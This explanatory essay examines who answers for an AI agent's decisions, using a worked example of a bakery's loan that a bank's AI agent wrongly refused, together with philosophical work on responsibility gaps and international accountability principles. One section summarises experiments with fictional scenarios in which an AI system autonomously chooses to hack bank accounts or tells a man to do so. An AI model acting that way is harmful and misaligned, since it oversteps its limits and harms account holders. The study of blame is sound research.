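# Who answers for an AI system's decisions: identifiable and traceable responsibility before harm occurs

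## What it means to be responsible for an AI system's decision

Being responsible for what an AI system decides or does means having to answer for it by explaining the decision, correcting it if it is wrong and repairing any harm. Responsibility is difficult to assign because several parties usually contribute to a single decision. For example, one company may train a model, another may build a product on it, a third may buy the product and use it on the public, and an employee may pass on the result. People who disagree about who is responsible are also sometimes using different meanings of the word.

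### A refused loan

Suppose the owner of a small bakery applies to her bank for a loan to buy a second oven. The bank assesses such applications with an AI agent, a system that takes actions to achieve a goal someone has set. The agent collects her accounts, looks up her credit history, scores the application and drafts a memo recommending refusal. A loan officer approves the memo and sends her a refusal letter. A firm with a nearly identical name had defaulted on a debt two years ago, and the agent recommended refusal because it wrongly attributed that default to the bakery.

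| Party | In the example | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the underlying model | A model that tends to merge records with similar names |
| Integrator | The software firm that turned the model into a lending agent | The agent's instructions and its access to credit databases, but no check on company registration numbers |
| Deployer | The bank | The choice of product, the lending policy, and a target of sixty files a day for each officer |
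| Loan officer | An employee of the bank | Approval of the memo |
| Affected person | The baker | An application form on which she wrote her trading name, not her registered one |

Banks already do much of this. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at the Canadian-American bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Outside suppliers had implemented a third of the AI uses in British finance, up from 17% two years earlier, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A bank that builds its own agent is both integrator and deployer.

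The division of labour follows from how an agent is built. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the parts: a language model that reasons and plans, written instructions, memory, tools for acting on other systems, and protocols for communicating with them. In the loan example, the developer controls the model and the integrator controls most of the rest. The bank decides how much a human takes part. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from directing and approving every step to only observing. The bank has formally chosen "agent operates, human approves", but with sixty files a day, the officer may be closer to observing.

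### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the different senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane, and the courts held him responsible for the deaths and the lost property. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI. It assumes the people involved are sane and uses four senses of responsibility: causal, role, liability and moral.

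**Causal responsibility** belongs to anyone who helped cause the outcome, even in a minor way. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the loan case, the set includes the other firm's default, the model's tendency to merge names, the missing registration check, the trading name on the form and the officer's approval. Together these conditions were enough to produce the refusal, but if any one were removed, the rest would not have been. The developer, the integrator, the officer, the agent and the bank that deployed it were therefore all causes. The baker was also a cause because she wrote the trading name, though nobody would blame her for it.

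**Role-responsibility** consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The officer's task is to review memos, the integrator has a contractual duty to supply a working product, and the bank has the legal duties of a lender. Porter and colleagues set four criteria for a fair role: it should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. An officer who must check every memo against the underlying records and also clear sixty files a day has a role that probably fails the last two criteria.

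**Liability** means exposure to legal punishment or an order to pay. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, a claimant suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The baker would most obviously sue the bank, because she dealt with it directly. The integrator made its promises to the bank, and contractual duties seldom extend to outsiders. If the officer was careless, the bank may have to pay even if it was not at fault itself, since employers can be liable for their employees' wrongs. The liable party may therefore not be the one whose lapse caused the harm. It is also possible that nobody is liable, if the court does not regard a refused loan as a harm that the law compensates.

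**Moral responsibility** has two grades. An outcome is attributable to people if they helped to cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect of them. If the memo showed a score without its source, the officer could hardly have known about the mix-up. The manager who set the target of sixty files could have set a lower one, and could have foreseen that checking would suffer. The same is largely true of the integrator's engineers, if they knew about the model's trouble with names. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as reducible to that of its members, so on their view blaming the bank ultimately means blaming people in it. The bank itself can still be legally liable.

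The AI agent appears under only two of these headings. It was a cause of the refusal and it had a task, but Porter and colleagues deny that it can have duties, be liable or deserve blame. Their legal reason is the fact that no legal system recognises AI systems as persons. Their moral reason is that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does, which is a philosophical position, though most of the literature shares its conclusion. Whether or not the moral reason holds, the legal fact means the baker cannot sue the agent.

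### Answering to somebody

Porter and colleagues leave mostly implicit *to whom* an actor is responsible, which is central to the study of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

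Each part of the definition excludes something that people loosely call accountability. A bank that describes its lending agent on its website is being transparent, but no particular forum is examining it. A bank that consults small businesses before buying the agent is being responsive, but it is not justifying anything it has done. A bank that answers the baker's letter as a courtesy, and would lose nothing by answering poorly, is only supplying information. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes accountability from supplying information. But he prefers the broader word "consequences", because in many countries an ombudsman cannot formally punish anyone and can still be very effective in obtaining redress.

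Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, turns this relationship into a sequence of steps for AI, and mentions bank loans among the decisions it might cover. Applied to the bakery, with a financial ombudsman as the forum, it runs as follows:

1. *Delegation.* The bank hands the assessment of applications to the agent. This step also takes in the work of designing, deploying and maintaining it.
2. *Request.* The baker complains, and the ombudsman asks the bank to explain the refusal.
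3. *Response.* The bank produces the memo and the records behind it.
4. *Debate.* The baker points out that the default belongs to another firm, and the bank replies.
5. *Judgement.* The ombudsman decides whether the bank treated her properly. If the evidence is incomplete, the case goes back to debate or to a new request.
6. *Sanction.* The bank has to reconsider the application, compensate her or accept public criticism.
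7. *Update.* The integrator adds a check on registration numbers.

Kun observes that writing on accountable AI usually focuses on the request and the response, often skips the debate and rarely mentions the update. Yet the update is the purpose of the process in this account, since penalties matter mainly as a way to improve later conduct. In some cases, a request alone may prompt the bank to have the agent fixed.

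Kun has the forum put its questions about the AI to "a responsible party", though the chapter's title suggests that the AI itself might answer them. The loan case shows why it is better to read the responsible party as the one who answers. A language model can produce an explanation when asked, but a sanction has to reach someone who can pay the compensation or order the repair. The case also differs from the usual picture of delegation, because the agent's user is the bank, and the baker never delegated anything to the agent. She has a claim to an answer because the decision was about her. Bovens's definition allows this, since a forum need not be the party that gave the actor its powers, and courts, for instance, usually are not.

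### Looking forward and looking back

The ombudsman's inquiry begins after the refusal, but somebody at the bank could have asked months earlier whose job it was to make sure that the agent did not confuse one firm with another. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility forward-looking. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) define it as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about, and they use the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of what "seeing to it" requires. The responsible person must be satisfied that some process is in place that will bring the result about, check from time to time that it still works, and change or replace it when it no longer does.

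A head of lending with this duty need not inspect every file. She could require a registration check, have staff compare a sample of refusals with the source records each month, and suspend the agent if errors turned up. If she did all this, an occasional mix-up would not mean she had failed in her responsibility. A bank that had never looked for mix-ups would simply have been lucky if it had made none. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) recommends forward-looking work of this kind, in which a bank establishes, before giving an agent power, the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

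Backward-looking responsibility concerns an event that has already happened. It includes at least three things that need separate justification: having to account for the event, deserving blame for it, and having to make up for it. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of suddenly slapping someone in the middle of a conversation. She may fairly demand an explanation, even if it turns out that you had a seizure and deserve no blame, because a reasonable suspicion that you were in control is enough to justify the demand. A person may also have to make up for damage without deserving blame. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he owes the owner something, although he could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the shop.

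These differences matter to a dispute about how far responsibility for AI should extend. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics states that ethical responsibility and liability "should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors" according to their roles. In an earlier version of their paper, Porter and colleagues call this misguided. They argue that having a role is necessary but not sufficient for liability or blame, because a system can cause harm through unforeseen behaviour even when everyone involved has done their job properly. This seems right about blame, and such cases are one source of what writers on AI call responsibility gaps. The argument is much weaker against a duty to explain the decision and correct it. The baker can reasonably expect the bank to do both before anyone has established whether somebody there was at fault.

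People can also settle in advance who will bear a loss. Someone who hires a car may agree to pay part of the repair costs after an accident, whoever caused it. Lawyers and economists call arrangements that apply before any harm *ex ante*, and those that follow harm, such as compensation, fines and punishment, *ex post*. The car-hire agreement combines the two, since the parties agree beforehand who will pay afterwards. The prospect of ex post measures can also change what people do beforehand. A bank that expects an ombudsman to examine its refusals may test its agent more carefully, and Bovens notes that actors often adjust their policies because they anticipate a bad verdict.

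The claim under examination has the same mixed form. It holds that every AI system that affects people should have a responsible party, that this party should be settled before the system goes into use, and that the people affected should be able to reach it. The claim sets three requirements, and a bank could meet any one of them without the others. An *identifiable party* is a person or organisation that has to explain the system's decisions, correct them and repair the harm they do. *Traceability* means that trustworthy records lead from a particular decision back to the parties that shaped and authorised it. *Accessibility* means that the affected person can find the responsible party, get an answer from it and obtain a remedy. If the bank names its head of lending as the responsible party but keeps no record of which files the agent consulted, the baker can write to that person but won't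 learn why she was refused. If it keeps perfect records but offers her only an automated reply, she will never see the explanation they contain.

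## Why responsibility for AI decisions gets lost

Every party in the loan case could give the baker a reason to complain to someone else. The officer relied on the memo, the bank relied on the integrator's product, and the integrator relied on the developer's model. The developer may not have known that anyone would use the model to match company records. Some of these reasons are poor excuses, but others may be valid even though the refusal was plainly a mistake.

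### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reconsiders these barriers for machine learning. It attributes them to how firms produce software and how institutions adopt it, rather than to the nature of software. The paper is a conceptual analysis with examples, so it explains how each barrier works but does not measure how often each one defeats a complaint.

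*Many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed a little. Nissenbaum found it at several levels. In a software company, no single person makes all the development decisions. Groups of engineers write separate modules and borrow others from outside, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware instead of the code. Machine learning adds more stages. One team decides what a model should learn and chooses the data, another picks the type of model, a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best, and others monitor it in use. An error can enter at any stage and grow at a later one. Many firms also start from a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, which adds all the people who worked on that model.

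In the loan case, the model's tendency to merge similar names might come from the developer's training data or from the measure the developer used to pick the final version. The integrator then used this general-purpose model for a narrow task in which small differences between names matter a great deal. Cooper and colleagues would at least partly blame the developer if it had failed to specify what the model was for. They regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

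*Bugs* become a barrier when people accept software errors as a natural hazard. Which errors count as unavoidable changes over time, because leaving an error in starts to look careless once engineers have a tool that catches it. Machine learning makes it more believable that errors are unavoidable, since a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs at that level, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as expected. Suppose the integrator told the bank that its agent matched records correctly in 98% of files and that the baker was among the other 2%. The figure could be accurate, but the integrator still decided to sell a product with that error rate and without the check on registration numbers that would have caught this error.

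The *computer as scapegoat* is an old worry in business too. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer for a harm to blaming the bullet for a shooting, which the bullet helped cause but did not intend. If the loan officer tells the baker that "the system declined you", he correctly names one cause but leaves out his own approval, the bank's target of sixty files a day and the missing check.

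Machine learning gives firms some new ways to deflect blame. A firm can point out that its model stays within a guaranteed error rate, even though someone chose that rate. It can also blame chance, because training the same model on the same data in a different order may produce a model that behaves differently. Cooper and colleagues note that a firm could even switch between excuses, defending a wrong decision by saying that the model as a whole performed to specification, then calling the decision a bug if nobody accepted that.

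*Ownership without liability* means that firms claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. They cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine a system, and they deny liability for harm in their terms of service. The integrator's contract with the bank might describe every memo as advisory and also forbid the bank to inspect how the agent matches names. Those terms would limit what the baker could find out, even though she never signed the contract. Sellers may also blame the user, as in Cooper and colleagues' example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. The loan officer could be blamed in a similar way, a position Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

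Some evidence suggests that people can lower these barriers. Many computer scientists traced discriminatory outputs to biased data and developed training methods to counteract it, when they could have dismissed the outputs as a bug or an inherent property of learning from data. Cooper and colleagues take this as a model for other kinds of harm. The example is encouraging because it suggests that researchers now regard addressing such problems as part of their job, but it does not establish that any firm answered to a person whom its model had treated unfairly.

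### The argument from lack of control

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly hide a responsible party who exists. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the more radical claim that with learning machines there may be nobody to find. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
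2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual. Someone who burns down his house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates. Its maker and its operator cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, and they cannot read what it has learned from the numbers inside a neural network.
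4. Human supervision is often impossible or too expensive. The machine may have information that the operator lacks, or work too fast for anyone to follow.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias adds that the gap will widen, because society will not give up such machines when simpler ones cannot do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some mistakes in order to learn.

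The argument is fairly persuasive about the particular wait, but the manufacturer may still be responsible for selling the lift. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point".

The integrator could not have known that its agent would attribute that default to the baker's business. But it could have known that an agent matching records by name would sometimes confuse two firms, that a wrongly refused loan harms a business, and that checking registration numbers would prevent many such errors. That knowledge was enough to decide whether to release the product, and with what warnings and safeguards. Whoever made that decision is responsible for it by the standard in step 1, because they had control over it and could foresee the kind of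 harm it risked.

One possible reply from Matthias is that statistical knowledge is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because errors can still occur even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly. That may be right about a single error, but a manufacturer needs the error rate to decide whether to sell a lift or fit it with a manual override.

His other, better reply is that there may have been no safer system to sell. He describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very rare and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if users know the system's limits. It would be more accurate to say that the programmer is responsible for the trade-off and had good reason to make it. A frightened patient has reason to ask why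 she chose it, and she can explain. The reply does not help the bank much, because its staff could have checked the registration number or assessed the application without the agent.

No one is to blame for a harm if releasing the system was reasonable and careful testing would not have revealed even that kind of harm. Such cases should become rarer with experience. Once one lending agent is known to have confused two firms, later sellers can hardly call the problem unforeseeable. Such cases are also rarer with systems that do not learn in use. If the model in the lending agent stays fixed between updates, the integrator can test the same model that the bank will run.

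Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to confront large technology firms, including Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This remedy targets those who have power and escape responsibility for using it, a problem closer to Nissenbaum's ownership without liability than to a lack of control.

### Four gaps with different causes

Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that doing so hides several problems with different causes, some of them older than AI. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

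A *culpability gap* exists when something goes wrong and nobody can fairly be blamed. It arises because many people contribute to the outcome and because AI systems are hard to predict and understand, so each contributor may have a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car that depends on its driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Together they might cause a crash that none of them could have predicted alone. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated.

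A *moral accountability gap* arises when people lose the ability to explain their actions to one another, whether or not blame is at issue. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system, for example, may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The causes include opaque models, long chains of decisions, commercial secrecy and a lack of occasions on which people have to explain themselves. The loan officer has this problem if the memo gives him only a score, because he can't explain why the bank refused the loan even though he signed the refusal.

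The *public accountability gap* affects citizens who want an explanation from a public agency. Officials who dealt with people face to face used to have considerable discretion. Much of it has passed to data analysts and to the programmers who turn legislation into software. The public rarely sees their work, and many of them are employed by private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in some US states' welfare systems. Agencies also exchange far more data now, so a citizen may struggle to find out who introduced an error. The baker would face this gap only if her lender were a public body, such as a state development bank.

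An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design, manage or use a system do not see or do not fulfil their duty to prevent harm. Some are unaware of the duty. For example, a manager at a technology company might sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy or well-being are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, like soldiers who have had too little training with a new AI weapon and cannot resist pressure to misuse it. In the loan case, the integrator's engineers might assume that the bank checks registration numbers, while the bank assumes that the product does. The loan officer may know that he should check the memos but not have the time.

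Active responsibility is the only one of the four gaps that concerns conduct before harm. The others appear afterward, when someone asks for an explanation or for somebody to blame. A gap in active responsibility can exist even at a bank whose agent has never confused two firms. It can also make blame harder to assign later, because everyone involved can say that the check was someone else's task.

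Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to grouping these problems under one name. He reserves the term for a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can assign and how much strong intuitions support. Solving the other problems might leave this mismatch in place. For example, an AI system that explained its outputs could help public agencies give citizens better answers and still leave nobody to blame. The objection is mainly about terminology. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would agree that a remedy for one gap may not work for another, which is why they criticise proposals that rely only on explainable AI or only on new liability rules.

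### Does the gap exist?

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap, and others, including Königs, doubt that such gaps would matter much. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020) rejects both the pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that AI creates one. As Da Silva summarises it, Tigard's argument is that people hold each other responsible in many ways, so they can still demand reasons when blame is inappropriate. The baker may have no grounds to blame an officer who could not have known about the mix-up, but she can ask the bank why it trusted the agent to match records, and she can judge whether its reasons were good. On this view, Matthias found a limit to one way of holding people responsible and wrongly concluded that there was no responsibility at all.

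This is a strong reply to the claim that *nobody is responsible*, but weaker support for the claim that nothing is missing. Da Silva points out that an explanation may not fill a culpability gap when the victim needs redress. The baker who learns exactly why she was refused may still have lost the income from a second oven.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI produces too much responsibility. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes it to the parents to acknowledge his part and explain what care he took. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. For a person to be answerable for a harm, he considers it sufficient that she caused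 or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not careless.

Many people can meet the condition at once. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer designs a car to speed up when the road looks clear, and its owner fits fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The car misreads a gap in the fog, accelerates and skids. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, but both people have to answer for it. Each person's obligation to answer does not shrink as more people share it, although Kiener allows that a larger contribution may create a stronger obligation. The developer, the integrator, the bank and the officer would probably all owe the baker an answer on this account. The firm that defaulted also contributed to her being refused, but it had no obligation to protect her from lending errors.

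David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, does not accept strict answerability. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and he explicitly excludes the lorry driver. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive and offers his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes. He also accepts that there may be no one to blame in such cases, but challenges defenders of the gap to explain why anyone would need blame once a fair system of answering was in place. Compensation seems to be one possible reason, though a law could provide for it without blaming anybody.

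If Kiener is right, the practical problem becomes whom to hold answerable. Holding dozens of people answerable is not feasible, and picking a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The baker could write to all four parties and receive four incomplete replies. Kiener suggests that people can escape the dilemma by *taking* responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them answerable. His argument concerns what happens after harm, but a party could give the same permission before a system goes into use, so that nobody would have to choose among the contributors later.

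Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues instead that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a wrong distribution of control over an artificial agent. The division is useful because the single word "gap" tends to confuse the two problems. The bank might have both. If it kept no record of which databases the agent consulted, nobody could establish where the error began, and better records would help. If the officer had the formal power to approve memos but no practical power to check them, even perfect records would not correct the distribution of control.

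### Whom people blame

Philosophers in this debate often appeal to intuitions about who should answer for a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested these intuitions in five online experiments. They recruited 50 people from Britain and the United States for the first and about 160 for each of the others. Participants read a fictional report in which an AI system and a man named Henry Brown were involved in the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

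The researchers varied who chose the goal and who chose the means. In two versions they swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the man did the hacking. Each row below gives average ratings from a different group.

| Scenario | Man: cause | Man: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Man asks AI for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
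| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |
| AI tells man to hack the bank | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| AI asks man for money, man chooses hacking | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

Participants assigned most of the blame to whoever chose the crime, but they judged the man more harshly than the AI. When he chose hacking in response to a vague request, his blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. When one party explicitly ordered the other to hack the bank, the man received more blame whether he gave or received the order. Giving the AI its own goal as well as the choice of means did not significantly change its blame ratings.

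Another experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the man ordered the hack, and the developer had discovered in testing that the system could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Blame averaged 88 for the man, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI. The developer had the highest foreseeability rating, 81, compared with 71 for the man. When the man had asked only for money and the developer had neglected security testing, participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. Compared with the earlier experiment, adding the developer lowered the man's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

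Carro and Lagnado found that participants continued to hold humans responsible even when the AI had acted autonomously, but this is weaker evidence against the responsibility gap than they suggest. The gap is a claim about whether blame would be justified, and a survey can only establish whether people are inclined to blame. On Da Silva's definition, that inclination is part of a gap, which exists when people strongly wish to hold someone responsible and no one deserves it. The scenarios also included a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests, so participants already had a culpable human to blame. A harder test would describe a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

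The experiments provide useful evidence about ordinary judgement, which matters because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Participants gave an AI system high blame ratings, although it cannot pay compensation or answer for itself in court. This makes Nissenbaum's worry about scapegoats plausible but does not confirm it, since participants rated each party separately and could have given everyone 100. The report also said that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which may have raised its scores. All the scenarios concerned a bank hack, and Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that the findings may not extend to other contexts or countries. Earlier studies they review had mixed results. People blamed humans less than automated vehicles, but in an agricultural case they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that had made the same decision.

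Real cases are also less clear than these reports, which told participants exactly what each party had done. The final experiment used a more complicated story, describing the AI system as two components: a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the man had asked only for money, his average blame was 28, compared with 50 for the same action in the earlier experiment, which treated the AI as a single system. The two groups took part in separate studies, and the later group was about eight years older on average, so the description may not account for the whole difference. But the result fits the problem of many hands, since naming more contributors, even if the additions are only parts of a machine, may make each person seem less responsible.

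## The argument that every AI system needs an identifiable responsible party

If the contributors to a decision can all point to one another afterwards, an obvious remedy is to settle beforehand which of them will answer. The argument for doing this with every AI system has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who are subject to consequential decisions have a claim to an answer and, if the decision wronged them, to repair.
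2. Only a party that can explain the decision, change the system and pay for the harm can satisfy this claim.
3. Present AI systems cannot do these things, so the party must be a person or an organisation.
4. If nobody settles in advance who this party is, affected people often cannot find one afterwards.
5. Somebody should therefore settle who it is before the system goes into use.

Without premise 4, the argument would show only that someone must eventually answer, and courts could work out who case by case. The word "often" makes this a practical argument rather than a strict proof. It succeeds if failures to find anyone are common or serious enough to justify the effort of naming a party each time. The conclusion is also broader than the opening premise, which covers only consequential decisions.

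No party in the loan case could do all three things in Premise 2 by itself. The bank can pay the baker and reconsider her application, but the integrator would have to add the check on registration numbers, and only the developer can retrain the model. It is therefore more reasonable to read Premise 2 as requiring a party that can get these things done, even if others do some of the work. The bank would meet this standard if its contract obliged the integrator to hand over records and repair faults, and if the bank could stop using the agent in the meantime. The bank can negotiate such terms before it buys the product, but it will have much less bargaining power once there is a dispute.

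### How international principles word the demand

The best-known international statements of the demand are less specific than this argument. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, states in its AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* that organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning, to a degree that depends on their roles, the context and the state of the art. They should also make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that people can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The OECD says it chose the word "accountability" over "liability", which it uses for adverse legal consequences. By accountability, it means the expectation that organisations will make their systems work properly and demonstrate this, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing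 audits.

In its recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, assigns responsibility to AI actors according to their roles. It also asks governments to ensure that people can always attribute responsibility to a natural person or an existing legal entity, including when someone seeks a remedy. This excludes any new kind of legal person created for machines.

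Neither text requires anyone to name the responsible party before a system goes into use. Both divide responsibility by role, so in the loan case the developer, the integrator and the bank would each be accountable for their own part. That is fair to the three companies, but the baker still would not know where to send her letter. The argument above would require someone to name the responsible party before the system is used, and to give people like her a way to contact that party.

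People who accept the argument may still want different things from it. They may be satisfied with a legal entity or insist on a named human, and they may include every AI system or only those that make consequential decisions. Applied to the bank, the combinations look like this:

| | Every AI system | Only consequential decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A legal entity | The bank answers for its lending agent, its website chatbot and its spam filter | The bank answers for its lending agent |
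| A named human | A named employee answers for each of the three | The head of lending answers for the lending agent |

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the state's "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate its output, give the worker a notice along with the decision and, on request, describe the employee data it used. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the bill has since been signed. The worker gains a check and some information, but the person who corroborates an output, like the loan officer who approved the memo about the bakery, is not necessarily the one who answers for it.

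Premise 2 favours a legal entity as the minimum, because few employees could pay for the harm a lending system does or order a supplier to repair the system. Naming a human is also useful, because staff at the bank may otherwise all assume that checking the system is someone else's job. But there is a risk that the bank will choose somebody to take the blame, so the choice of responsible party needs separate discussion.

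### Whether a responsibility gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that AI may leave nobody responsible for certain harms but deny that this is much of a problem. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case in which it would be unfair to blame anyone for the result of an autonomous system's action because the system is autonomous. He points out that an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks is to blame if it injures bystanders, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. A gap can therefore arise only when the harm did not result from carelessness or malice.

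If Königs is right, responsibility gaps would not remove the incentive to be careful, because careless and malicious people would still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment. He also considers the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, that killing people disrespects them if nobody is responsible for their deaths. Königs replies that saving a single life matters more than sending a message of respect, and that an army can express respect in other ways. He argues the same about self-driving cars and robots at work. If these prevented many deaths, the lack of a culprit for the remaining accidents would be a poor reason to give them up.

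Most of this is compatible with premise 1, because Königs is writing about blame, and the baker's claim to an explanation does not depend on blame. Königs suggests that it might be just to make people pay for damage they caused blamelessly. His point about incentives also covers only the penalties that people could *justly* face, and he sets aside the ones they actually face. These can differ, because a careless engineer whom nobody can identify deserves blame but does not receive it.

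Königs acknowledges in his conclusion that it can be hard to determine how responsible each person is and how much care is enough with a new and unpredictable technology, so some people will get more blame than they deserve and others less. He calls this an epistemic problem rather than a genuine responsibility gap. Under either description, the difficulty of identifying responsible people after harm occurs is a reason to identify them beforehand.

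Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that Königs's position is inconsistent, because anyone who admits that responsibility gaps exist has admitted that there is a problem. Champagne reasons that responsibility is valuable because it helps people prevent harm, and a gap is an absence of it. He compares the term "responsibility gap" to "calamity", which implies suffering by definition, unlike "hurricane", since a hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody.

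This reply does not show how serious the problem is, or whether a system that saves lives would be worth having despite it. Königs also anticipated the reply, and would say that if a responsibility gap had to be a problem by definition, then gaps do not exist. Champagne would count that as progress, because he thinks that denying gaps exist is at least consistent.

Champagne's point about timing is more useful here. Once a truly autonomous machine is in use, its makers can argue that they did not cause a particular act, so any pressure on them has to come before release. He expects companies to put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences for whatever happens. This supports settling responsibility in advance. But Champagne means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he writes that nobody has built such robots yet. The makers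 of a lending agent have a weaker excuse, since they could foresee this kind of error.

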